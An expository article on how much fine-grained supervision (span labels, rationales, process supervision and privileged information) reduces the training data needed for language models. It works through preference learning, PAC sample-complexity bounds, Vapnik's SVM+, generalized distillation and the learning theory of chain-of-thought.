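# How Much Fine-Grained Supervision Reduces the Data Needed to Instill Intended Behavior

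## What is being compared, and how a saving in data is measured

Fine-grained supervision is any training signal that locates, explains or breaks down what was right or wrong, rather than only judging the whole. Outcome supervision judges only a finished answer or episode, through a preference, a score or a check of correctness. Developers of large language models use both. They first pretrain a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then adjust its behavior with much smaller sets of judgments about what it should produce. Collecting those judgments takes money and people's time, so it matters whether one detailed judgment can replace several plain ones. It also matters whether the detail changes how the model handles requests unlike any in its training data.

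### One answer, judged in several ways

Suppose a user asks a model what causes the tides. The model writes an answer, A, with twelve sentences and 300 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The seventh sentence falsely claims that the Sun has no effect on the tides, and the other eleven are true. The model also writes a slightly shorter answer, B, that leaves out this claim.

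An annotator who gives an outcome-level preference compares the two and records that B is better, but not whether the reason was the error, the length or the tone. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) criticizes preference data for this reason. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes pairwise comparisons as easy to collect but low in information, since they omit the strength of the preference and the reasons for it.

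A span label marks a stretch of text in the model's answer as good or bad. In the data Wu and colleagues collected, each label consists of an error category, a start token and an end token. For example, an annotator would mark the seventh sentence of A as a factual error.

A rationale is the reason for a label. A written rationale gives that reason in words, such as "B is better because A wrongly denies the Sun's influence." *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added written rationales to preference pairs. A highlight rationale marks the part of the input that justifies the label, such as the words that make a film review negative, whereas a span label marks text that the model wrote. For images, the usual equivalent of a highlight is a bounding box, a rectangle around the part that justifies the label.

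Process supervision attaches a signal to each intermediate step of a solution. In the tides case, an annotator could treat every sentence as a step and mark all twelve. The method suits mathematics better, where a model writes out a chain of thought, the intermediate text before its final answer, and a single wrong step can spoil the rest. Developers can use these step-level marks to train a process reward model, which scores each step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution.

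### How a preference trains a model

The standard method rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and the chance that a judge picks B over A is

P(B beats A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) outlines how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the formula. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that maps a question and an answer to one number, so that the formula gives the annotators' recorded choices the highest possible probability. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise the scores. A penalty, weighted by a constant β, limits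 how far the language model drifts from its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They showed that at the optimum of the penalized objective, the reward of an answer y equals β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can compute straight from the pairs:

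loss = −log σ( β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] − β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Each update makes B more probable and A less probable, and the change is larger when the model currently ranks A above B.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a single weight applies to all 300 tokens of A. The update lowers the probability of the eleven true sentences along with the false one. This error tends to cancel out over many pairs, because true sentences appear in both winning and losing answers, while false ones appear mostly in losing answers. A finer label might reduce the number of pairs needed. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on their span labels and used them to give a reward at the end of each segment, +1 for no error and −1 for an error, whereas the ordinary method gives one reward at the end of the whole answer.

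### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A preference between two responses therefore carries at most 1 bit, or about 1.6 bits if the annotator can also call a tie. It carries less when the result is predictable. If a reward model already gives one response a 90% chance of being preferred, the annotator's choice adds 0.47 bits on average.

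A span label marks one continuous stretch of text, and 300 tokens contain 300 × 301 / 2 = 45,150 such stretches. If all were equally likely beforehand, marking one conveys log₂ 45,150, or about 15.5 bits. Marking each of the twelve sentences right or wrong conveys at most 12 bits. A written rationale of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 830 bits, and actually far fewer because English is predictable.

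The bit count is an upper limit on the information in a label. Some of those bits may be noise, some may be irrelevant to the intended behavior, and some may repeat what the model has already learned. The count therefore does not show that one span label can replace fifteen preferences.

Real span labels contain noise. When two annotators marked the same 300 examples for Wu and colleagues, they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, though they agreed reasonably well on which sentence or part of a sentence contained it. Picking one sentence out of twelve takes only 3.6 bits, so most of the 15.5 bits would record where a particular annotator happened to start and stop.

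Even a preference can contain irrelevant bits. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked about the sentiment of a text and answered "Positive." and then "Positive sentiment." A choice between these is close to a coin toss, so it carries nearly a full bit, but almost none of that information concerns what people want from the model.

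The problem is larger when a model is trained to copy text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that imitation supplies information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while rewarding only right answers supplies about 1 bit per attempt. In its example, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems can supply at most 320,000 bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that copying a worked solution gives a model no way to separate the bits that matter from the many others, whereas a reward correlates only with the features that matter. In its experiment, training could change only 13 numbers in a model that already solved 76% of a set of school mathematics problems. Rewards for correct answers raised this to 91%, and imitation of worked solutions raised it to 83%. Because the experiment limited how much the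 model could change rather than how many examples it saw, it is evidence about the relevance of the information in each signal but does not measure a saving in data.

Such small changes can suffice only because the model already had most of the needed ability. Beren Millidge's essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which is labeled speculative, argues that a few bits are enough when the wanted behavior is close to what the model already does, but far too few to teach a language from scratch. In the tides example, a model that represents the seventh sentence as false but has no habit of leaving falsehoods out may need little more than a few preferences, while a model that doesn't represent how the Sun affects the tides gains more from being shown where the error is.

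The ratio of 15.5 to 1 also doesn't limit how much data finer labels can save, because it compares the most information each type of label can carry. If a typical preference provided 0.1 useful bits and a typical span label provided 3, the ratio of useful information would be 30 to 1.

### Sample complexity

In learning theory, sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a stated error with a stated confidence. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) uses a formal version, the smallest number of examples with which some learning method achieves an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of the data and whichever rule in a given class is the true one.

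The answer depends on how rich the class of candidate rules is. This is measured by the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, a rule might accept an answer if a weighted sum of its scores on 50 features (length, tone, factual errors and so on) passes a threshold. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 51.

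When the class contains a perfect rule, the number of examples needed is on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The lower bound was known for decades, and Hanneke proved that a suitable method attains it. For a fixed confidence, this is about d/ε, so halving the error doubles the number of examples needed. When no rule in the class is perfect, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical guarantee as order d/ε², which is twenty times as many examples when ε is 5%.

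This suggests that a finer label could save data by reducing d. With 50 features and a target error of 5%, d/ε is about 1,000. If span labels let the learner discard all but five features that concern factual accuracy, d falls to 6 and d/ε to 120. These numbers show how the data requirement scales, but they are not estimates of how many examples a project would need. The explicit lower bound in Hanneke's paper, (d − 1)/(32ε), gives only 31 examples for the 50-feature class, and the theory covers the worst possible distribution, which a pretrained model answering ordinary questions may not face.

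### The saving factor

In experiments, the natural measure is the saving factor, which is the number of outcome-labeled examples needed to reach a given performance divided by the number of finely labeled examples needed to reach it. Most papers instead report the difference in score at one fixed number of examples. The two measures can lead to very different conclusions, as an invented pair of learning curves shows.

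| Labeled examples | Score with preferences | Score with span labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 64 |
| 2,000 | 64 | 68 |
| 4,000 | 68 | 70 |
| 8,000 | 70 | 71 |
| 16,000 | 71 | 71.5 |
| 32,000 | 71.5 | 71.7 |

Span labels reach scores of 64, 68, 70, 71 and 71.5 with half the examples that preferences need, so the saving factor is 2 throughout. Their advantage in score shrinks from 4 points to 0.2 along the rows, but this does not mean that they help only when data are scarce. If span labels had scored 71.5 with 8,000 examples, the gap in that row would be only 1.5 points, but the saving factor would be 4. If they had scored 75, there would be no saving factor to calculate, because preferences never reach that score.

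*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) also warns that comparing losses directly is misleading. It fits a curve to a reference method's results and estimates how many data points that method would need to match a new one. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) averages the horizontal distance between two learning curves over the range of scores that both reach. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding a short description of the task to each input was worth about 3,500 labeled examples. Because this figure is a difference and not a ratio, its relative size depends on the dataset. Adding 3,500 examples makes a dataset of 500 eight times as large, but enlarges the task's full set of 392,702 by less than 1%.

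Le Scao and Rush also ran what was in effect a placebo control. To test whether the meaning of the answer words mattered, they replaced words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. The advantage fell from 3,500 examples to about 3,350 on the sentence task, and from 90 to 12 on a task with only 250 examples.

The measured saving also depends on the baseline. Asghari and colleagues matched the result of ordinary RLHF on 200,000 preferences with fewer than 20,000, a more than tenfold saving, using plain preferences in both cases. The gain came from collecting preferences on the model's latest answers, changing the training rule, and choosing pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. The preferences came from a simulator built on a larger model, and the paper's 1,000-fold figure is an extrapolation to a million preferences. Finer labels that cut the data needed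 by ordinary RLHF to a third might save nothing compared with a baseline this efficient.

### What counts as data

Even with a fair baseline, a saving in data depends on the unit used to measure it, and papers choose different units. Wu and colleagues paid annotators about $1.65 per question for either preferences or span labels, and both took about 6 minutes. For preferences, an annotator compared four answers in six pairs, while for span labels, an annotator marked up a single answer and rewrote it. The two kinds of feedback are therefore about equal when measured in questions or minutes, but preferences require four times as many answers to be read. They also produce six pairwise judgments per question, while span labels produce none.

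Annotator time is the unit closest to a developer's budget, and a label that takes three times as long must cut the number of examples needed by more than a factor of three to be worth collecting. Just and colleagues found that about 3,000 preference pairs with written rationales matched about 9,000 without them, a saving factor of 3 in examples. A language model wrote the rationales, so they took no extra annotator time, but they lengthened every example, so the saving in training tokens must be smaller than 3. Work on pretraining routinely measures data in tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes two recipes as 2.29 and 5.17 times as data-efficient as the standard one, measured in tokens of unlabeled text.

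Data can also be counted in rollouts, the answers a model generates during training to be graded. The mathematics run in *LoRA Without Regret* used 10,000 problems and 320,000 rollouts. Halving the rollouts would save computing but require just as many problems. One experiment by Wu and colleagues concerns this kind of saving. They report that scoring toxicity sentence by sentence is more "sample efficient" than scoring whole outputs, because toxicity fell in fewer training steps. An existing classifier supplied both kinds of score, so the experiment does not show a saving in human labels.

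### Text to imitate, and unfamiliar questions

Some detailed feedback combines a judgment of the model's output with new text for the model to learn from. A span label is only a judgment, whereas a corrected answer or worked solution gives the model new text to imitate, which may teach facts and phrasing that a judgment doesn't contain. Written rationales fall in between. Just and colleagues keep the DPO loss for the preference pair and add a term that trains the model to generate the rationale, so their threefold saving could come from a clearer judgment or from practice at writing explanations. A fair test of the judgment alone would give the comparison model an equal amount of other text to learn from.

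Another limit of the theory and most learning curves is that they measure error only on new examples from the same source as the training data. They don't measure out-of-distribution generalization, which is how a model behaves on inputs of a different kind. In UltraFeedback, one of the public preference datasets that Just and colleagues used, the preferred answers average 1,305 characters and the rejected ones 1,124. A model that had learned only to favor length would probably beat chance on such pairs, but go wrong on questions where padding hides mistakes. A mark on the false sentence about the Sun counts against that shortcut in a way that a bare preference does not. To find out whether the mark helps, a developer would have to test both models on more questions about the sea and on questions about a different subject, such as medicine. A label type could reduce the data needed by a factor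 of three on the first set and not at all on the second, or the reverse.

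## Theory: information available only during training

Annotators mark errors and write reasons only for training examples, so a trained reward model scores new answers without these annotations. Learning theorists call such annotations privileged information, meaning information that is available for each training example but not when the model is used. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik proposed a framework for using it in 2006, which he and Akshay Vashist developed in *A new learning paradigm* (2009).

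Ordinary training data are pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. In Vapnik's framework they are triplets (x, x*, y), where a teacher has added the privileged information x*. The goal is still a rule that predicts y from x alone. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a biopsy, where x is the image, y is the diagnosis and x* is a pathologist's report that describes the cells in words. A surgeon in the middle of an operation has the image but can't wait for a report. In the tides example, x is the question with its answer, y is the verdict, and x* is the mark on the seventh sentence. The "teacher" is whatever supplies x*, which could also be an image from a better camera, a bounding box on a photograph or a hospital's later records.

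### Predicting each example's error allowance

Vapnik built the framework on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary and tries to leave a wide gap on either side. It gives each input a score w·x + b, a weighted sum of features plus a constant, and the sign of the score decides between the labels +1 and −1. Since real data seldom split cleanly, each training example i gets an error allowance ξᵢ, called its slack. The SVM minimizes

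½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A slack of 0 means the example lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the gap. A slack between 0 and 1 puts it on the correct side but inside the gap, and a slack above 1 puts it on the wrong side. The constant C sets the penalty on slack, and a small ‖w‖ makes the gap wide.

The learner therefore has to estimate the weights and also one slack for every example, so it always has more unknowns than examples. SVM+, Vapnik's modified method, replaces the separate slacks with one function of the privileged information, w*·x*ᵢ + b*. In the version that Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, analyzed in 2010, it minimizes

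½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σ (w*·x*ᵢ + b*)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·x*ᵢ + b*) and w*·x*ᵢ + b* ≥ 0.

The first term still penalizes a narrow gap, and the third still penalizes slack. The second, weighted by γ, keeps the slack function simple. Two examples with the same x* now have the same slack. If a pathologist describes two images as containing small clusters of abnormal cells of unclear origin, the learner can treat both as hard cases and avoid bending the boundary to fit them. With 1,000 images and 21 privileged features, SVM+ replaces 1,000 separate slacks with the 22 numbers in w* and b*. After training, the developer discards w* and b* and classifies new images with w and b.

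SVM+ requires more tuning than the ordinary SVM, with four settings to choose instead of two, according to Gavrilov's lecture slides *SVM+* (2012). The slides also show that SVM+ can fall back to the ordinary SVM as γ approaches zero, which is useful when the privileged information doesn't help.

### Why known slacks speed up learning

Suppose a teacher could supply the exact slack ξ⁰ᵢ that the best available rule needs on each example. The learner then looks for a rule f that satisfies yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξ⁰ᵢ on all the training data. The best rule satisfies all of these constraints, so the learner can discard any rule that breaks one.

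Consider a bad rule that would break its constraint on a fraction ε of new examples. It survives n training examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If there are M candidate rules, the chance that any bad one survives is at most M·e^(−εn), and this falls below δ once

n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The guaranteed error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For an infinite class of rules, the VC dimension takes the place of ln M.

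Without the slacks, the learner can't reject a rule for a single mistake, because even the best rule makes some. It has to compare error rates, and measured error rates fluctuate from sample to sample. For a rule whose true error rate is 25%, the typical fluctuation with n examples is √(0.25 × 0.75/n), or 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.14 points with 100,000. To tell a good rule from a slightly worse one, the learner needs enough examples to make the fluctuation smaller than the difference between their error rates. The guaranteed bound on the gap between the learned rule's error rate and the best rule's therefore shrinks only as 1/√n.

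A learner at the fast rate needs about 1,000 examples where one at the slow rate needs 1,000,000, because 1/1,000 equals 1/√1,000,000. This example comes from *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015). Vapnik and Izmailov compare 320 examples with 100,000. The fast rate reduces the number of examples by a factor of roughly 1/ε, where ε is how close the learner's error rate must come to that of the best rule. The factor is 10 for a target within ten percentage points and 1,000 for a target within a tenth of a point. Neither learner gets below the best rule's error rate.

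Real teachers do not know the slacks, so the learner must estimate the slack function from x*, which also takes data. Vapnik and Izmailov bound the final error by the error that the estimated slack function allows, plus a term of order (d + d*)/n, where d is the VC dimension of the decision rules and d* is that of the slack functions. In standard situations, the slack function is learned only at the slow rate, √(d*/n). The slow rate then applies to the small class of slack functions instead of the large class of decision rules.

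This invented example uses d = 1,000, d* = 10 and a target ε of 5%, and ignores constants and logarithms. Ordinary learning needs d/ε², or 400,000 examples. Known slacks would reduce this to d/ε, or 20,000. If the slack function must be estimated, √(10/n) + 1,010/n falls to 5% at about 31,000 examples, which keeps most of the reduction. If d* were also 1,000, the slow term √(d*/n) alone would require 400,000 examples, and the teacher would not reduce the number needed.

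### Poems about digits and the shapes of proteins

In their best-known 2009 test, Vapnik and Vashist trained a classifier to tell handwritten fives from eights in images of only 10 × 10 pixels. An independent expert wrote a poetic description of each training digit, and the researchers translated each description into 21 numbers. According to Gavrilov, these included "two-part-ness" on a scale of 0 to 5, tilt to the right from 0 to 3 and aggressiveness from 0 to 2. Vapnik's *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher* reproduces a second set of descriptions, which portrayed each digit as a character, such as "a sportsman or a warrior," and were coded on 31 scales. The classifier never received descriptions of the test digits.

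The 2009 paper reports that SVM+ did better than ordinary training on the practical problems it tested. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Lapin, Hein and Schiele later used the digits to test whether the learner needed the poetic descriptions at all. They gave each training image a weight and chose the weights by checking performance on other labeled images. With plenty of those images, this beat SVM+. The poems may therefore have helped mostly by showing which digits were typical and which were misleading. They could still be useful, because choosing the weights without them requires extra labeled images.

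The numbers were clearer for proteins, where the task was to distinguish protein families by their amino-acid sequences, with the three-dimensional structure as privileged information. In Vapnik's summary of 77 comparisons, SVM+ brought no improvement in 11 and cut the error rate by a factor of at least 1.6 in 39, including by a factor of five or more in 9 of those 39. For one pair of families the error rate fell from 22.8% to 2.3%, the same as for a classifier that used the structure itself. For another it stayed at 13.1%, although a classifier that used the structure had an error rate of only 2.2%. An informative x* is therefore not enough, because the sequence must also allow the learner to use the information in the structure. All these figures compare error rates at a fixed amount of data, so they do not give a saving factor.

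Vapnik and Izmailov also tried a more direct method, which they call knowledge transfer. The learner first estimates the privileged features from the ordinary ones, then uses its estimates as extra inputs. Their task was to find targets in aerial pictures. The ordinary inputs were 15 features from a wide-view, low-resolution camera, and the privileged ones were 116 features from a narrow-view, high-resolution camera. They trained on 64 to 192 pictures and averaged over 50 random subsets of each size. With 192 pictures, the method closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between the two cameras. The benefit grew with the number of pictures over this range, perhaps because the learner also needs examples to estimate the privileged features well.

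### What a useful teacher must supply

Pechyony and Vapnik worked out when privileged information leads to the fast rate. Ordinary empirical risk minimization picks the rule with the smallest loss on the training data. Their version, Privileged ERM, picks a rule together with a function of x*, and penalizes the pair when the rule's loss on an example exceeds the function's value.

Their demanding condition requires some function of x* to reproduce the best rule's loss on every possible example. If none does, the bound still shrinks at the fast rate, but toward the loss of the best function of x*, which may be higher than the best rule's. The pair of rule and function must also be learnable quickly, and this condition fails when very different pairs have almost the same loss.

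Pechyony and Vapnik give an example with four possible inputs on a line. The best rule has an error rate of 1/4 − 2ε, and a quite different rule has 1/4 + ε. With ε = 0.01 these are 23% and 26%, so an ordinary learner needs many examples to tell the rules apart, and it learns at the slow rate. They then construct privileged information that lets a learner reach the fast rate. The example proves that a teacher could provide such information, but not that annotators do.

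The complexity of the privileged information also matters. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem equals the sum of the dimensions of the two separate classes. In *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, Sharoni and Sabato (2023) found a counterexample in which each class has dimension d and the combination has dimension 3d. They also proved that for right-or-wrong losses the combined dimension is at most about 13.8(d + d* + 1), where d and d* are the dimensions of the two classes. The correction changes the constant in the bound but not its rate.

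Sharoni and Sabato's more important result is that Privileged ERM can't improve on the worst-case guarantee of ordinary training unless the capacity of the privileged class is similar to or smaller than that of the class of decision rules. In their setting, the function of x* marks training examples to ignore, such as those labeled by careless crowd workers. If that function is flexible enough to ignore almost any set of examples, the learner can keep a poor rule and ignore whatever contradicts it. High-resolution images are a natural example of privileged information with high capacity. Sharoni and Sabato leave open that such information could help in other ways, since the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the method will fail in practice.

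A written rationale can hold far more bits than an error category, but a learner could also fit a far larger set of functions to free text. For this method, a choice among five error types may therefore be more useful than a paragraph of explanation. Vapnik and Izmailov make a similar point about the biopsies. A pathologist's vocabulary permits far fewer rules than pixels do, because it suits only a theory of how cancer develops, while pixels can represent any object.

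### Generalized distillation

SVM+ works only for support vector machines. Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed a method for any kind of model, based on distillation, in which one model learns to copy the predicted probabilities of another. Their generalized distillation gives the two models different inputs:

1. Train a teacher model to predict y from x*.
2. Divide the teacher's scores for each training example by a constant T, the temperature, and convert them into probabilities. These are the soft labels, s.
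3. Train a student model, which sees only x, to minimize (1 − λ) × loss(y, student's prediction) + λ × loss(s, student's prediction).

If the teacher scores two classes 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 98% and 2%, while a temperature of 4 gives 73% and 27%. The constant λ sets how strongly the student is trained to imitate the teacher, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Later work uses the same arrangement with language-model teachers that receive feedback their students do not.

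Soft labels could help because they distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones. Suppose one answer won because its rival contained a factual error, and another won because its style was slightly better. The two preferences look equally certain if the labels record only the winner. A teacher model that reads the annotators' reasons might give the first winner a probability of 95% and the second 55%, so that the student learns less from the second.

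The argument for a faster rate adds up two errors, the teacher's and the student's in copying the teacher. Write |F| for the capacity of a model class. A student that learns alone has an error of order |Fₛ|/√n, plus the error εₛ of the best rule in its class. With a teacher, the bound becomes

(|Fₛ| + |Fₜ|)/n^α + εₗ + εₜ,

where εₜ is the error of the best teacher, εₗ is the error that remains when a student copies the teacher as well as it can, and α lies between ½ and 1. If α is ¾, and the teacher's capacity and the remaining errors are negligible, about 460 examples do the work of 10,000. If α is ½, the rate does not improve at all. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe that α usually exceeds ½, because soft labels contain more information per example, but they assume this rather than prove it.

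In the clearest simulation, each input has 50 random features, a hidden weighted sum of the features gives a score, and the label is 1 if the score plus some noise is positive. The privileged information is the score itself. With 200 training examples, adding the score raised accuracy from 88% to 95%. In another simulation, only three of the 50 features mattered, and providing those three as privileged information raised accuracy from 89% to 97%. In both cases, the privileged information comes close to giving away the answer. Fifty noise-free scores would be enough to solve for all 50 weights with simultaneous equations, whereas a noisy yes-or-no label is only weak evidence of which side of the boundary a point is on.

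### Reruns with more data, longer training and empty information

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, repeated the first simulation with larger training sets and found these accuracies:

| Training examples | Without privileged information | With generalized distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
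| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The paper concludes that distillation's advantage wears off as data accumulate. The gap in accuracy does vanish, but the table also shows that distillation reaches an accuracy of 0.95 with 200 examples, while ordinary training needs between 1,000 and 2,000, at least five times as many. The quality of the teacher limits this result, because no annotator can supply the exact distance of each example from the correct boundary.

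Their other reruns cast more doubt on the method. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had trained a student on digit images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with the full 28 × 28 images as privileged information, and reported gains with 300 and 500 examples. They had stopped training after 50 epochs, or passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues trained all the models for longer, the advantage disappeared. The student had only learned in fewer passes, not counting the 50 passes spent training its teacher.

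TRAM, a method that Collier and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a different problem. It trains a network with two output branches on top of shared layers. One branch receives the privileged information and shapes the shared layers, and the other learns to predict without it. Provodin and colleagues tested TRAM on data in which 30% of the labels came from an annotator who answered at random, and x* identified those labels. After a short training run, TRAM fitted the data better than an ordinary network. It performed just as well when they replaced x* with zeros, so the benefit came from the two-branch design. The ordinary network also caught up after enough training.

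They also compared the methods on four real datasets. In the first two rows below, a score of 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect ranking. The last two rows give the percentage of correct predictions. The teacher sees the privileged information at test time, so its score shows how much there was to gain from that information.

| Task | No privileged information | Generalized distillation | TRAM | Teacher |
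|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

Neither method improved results on any of them, and TRAM did worse on the last. For the purchases, x* recorded whether a shopper had clicked on the item or put it in the basket. This reveals an intention to buy, but the student can't learn from it if the shopper's other data don't reflect that intention.

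Provodin and colleagues give a simple calculation of this kind for the case where y is a weighted sum of ordinary and privileged features plus noise, and the two sets of features are independent. With 50 features of each kind, 200 examples, and equal variance from the noise and the privileged part, the expected squared error in the student's weights is 0.67 for ordinary regression and 0.84 for distillation. Distillation does worse because the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions, which contain the teacher's estimation errors as well as a part that depends on the privileged features and is effectively noise for the student. A teacher can still help by labeling extra unlabeled examples, and Provodin and colleagues attribute most of one earlier success to that.

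The real datasets are a weaker test of whether annotators' explanations help. Three of them contain roughly 90,000 to 900,000 examples, and the gain in the simulations had already disappeared at 2,000. In the asteroid data and the smoking and drinking data, the researchers set aside some of the original features as privileged, so x* did not explain the label. The results are good evidence that an arbitrary extra column of data won't help a well-trained model. They are much weaker evidence about a few thousand answers with the errors marked, where x* points to something the model can also find in x.

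### Explanations that rule out candidate rules

Explanations can also reduce the data needed without a teacher model or slack function. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam et al., 2023) treats an explanation as a restriction on how the model may reach its answer. For example, a doctor might specify that a skin-cancer classifier's output should not change when the photograph's background changes. The learner then picks the model with the fewest training errors among those that satisfy the constraints closely enough.

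Their bound on the error of the chosen rule has the form

error ≤ error of the best rule that satisfies the constraints + 2Rₙ(H′) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

H′ is the set of rules that roughly satisfy the constraints. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity of H′, which measures how well its rules can fit random labels on n examples. The bound for ordinary training is nearly the same, but it uses the full set H instead of H′ and the best rule overall instead of the best permitted rule. Explanations help when H′ is much smaller than H. The invented example of cutting 50 features to five uses the same idea.

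Pukdee and colleagues calculate the effect for weighted sums of features, assuming that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the explanation fixes the direction of the weights to within some angle. With 50 features and an angle of 10 degrees, their formula cuts the complexity term to about a quarter. That term shrinks as 1/√n, so ordinary training would need about 17 times as many examples to match it. At 45 degrees, it would need only twice as many. The explanation does not shrink the last term in the bound, so the overall saving is smaller than these figures. The rate remains 1/√n, so explanations lower the error only by a constant factor.

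These explanations also count as data. The learner checks the constraints on a sample of k inputs. If k is small, a rule can satisfy them on the sample but violate them on other inputs. But the inputs need no labels, so the explanations could come from a separate pool of examples that is easier to collect.

A wrong or incomplete explanation can exclude the best rule, and more preferences cannot restore it. For example, if annotators mark only factual errors and the learner treats everything unmarked as irrelevant, the constraints remove every rule that also penalizes a rude tone. Loosening the constraints can restore those rules, but it also makes H′ larger, so the explanations save less data.

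This bound, too, covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. A constraint can stop the model from relying on length even if length predicts every preference in the training set. It could therefore change how the model handles unfamiliar questions without reducing the number of labels needed for familiar ones. Pukdee and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained with explanations were more robust to changes in test conditions, but their theorem does not cover such changes.

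## Theory: learning from visible intermediate steps

A worked solution is also privileged information, since new questions come without one. But a model trained on worked solutions can produce its own, which it can't do with a pathologist's report. It writes a chain of thought for each new question and derives its answer from that chain.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) turned this into a learning problem in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. A next-token rule f takes a string of tokens and returns one more token. The model appends that token to the string and applies f again, T times in all. Of the T new tokens, the last is the answer and the others are the intermediate steps. The same f applies at every step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token.

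For example, let f return 1 if the last two tokens differ and 0 if they match. Starting from 01 with T = 3, it produces 1, then 0, then 1. A learner trained on final answers sees only that 01 leads to 1, while one trained on full chains sees 1, 0, 1, which gives it three outputs of f instead of one. Both are tested on predicting the last token for a new string. The chains are demonstrations to copy, not rewards for steps that the model wrote itself.

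### How the number of examples grows with the length of the chain

Let d be the VC dimension of the class of next-token rules, T the number of tokens in the chain, and ε the target error rate. Joshi and colleagues proved that, ignoring smaller terms, a learner needs at most about dT/ε examples if it sees only final answers, and about (d log T)/ε if it sees full chains. When T is 1,000, its natural logarithm is about 7.

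The proof counts how many ways the candidate rules can behave on the training data. With full chains, m examples show mT points at which f chose a token. A class of VC dimension d can behave in at most (emT/d)^d ways on mT strings. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of this count, d log(emT/d). When the steps are hidden, each question could have led to up to 2^T strings along the way. Replacing T with 2^T in the formula gives a logarithm that grows as dT.

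For some classes the linear growth is unavoidable. For any d and T, Joshi and colleagues constructed a class for which a learner trained on fewer than dT/2 final answers has, with probability at least 80%, an error rate of at least 25%. But if the class contains a finite number M of rules, their guarantee requires (2/ε)(ln M + ln(1/δ)) examples for both kinds of training, so it doesn't establish any saving from intermediate steps.

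*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) settled most of the remaining open questions. It showed that the number of examples needed to learn from full chains need not depend on the chain length T, while the number needed to learn from final answers alone can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in T, depending on the hypothesis class.

One of their constructions illustrates the difference. Each rule stores an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. The rule returns the next bit when given the beginning of its sequence, and returns 0 when given anything else. This class has a VC dimension of 1. Suppose the true sequence starts with 1,000 zeros and continues at random, T is 1,000, and each question is a string of between 1 and 1,000 zeros. The answer to a question with k zeros is bit number k + 1,000, so each answer reveals one random bit and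 nothing about the others. A learner needs about 3,900 answers to reach an average error of 1%. A full chain from k zeros shows the next 1,000 bits, which include the answers to all the shorter questions, so about 50 chains are enough to reach the same error. Doubling both T and the range of questions doubles the number of answers needed but doesn't change the number of chains.

Hanneke and colleagues obtained the slower rates, such as √T, by restricting where the 1s in the sequence can occur. They also proved that no single VC-style measure of a class can be used both to identify the classes with slower than linear growth and to bound that growth. Because growth can be slower than linear, a long chain doesn't guarantee a large saving.

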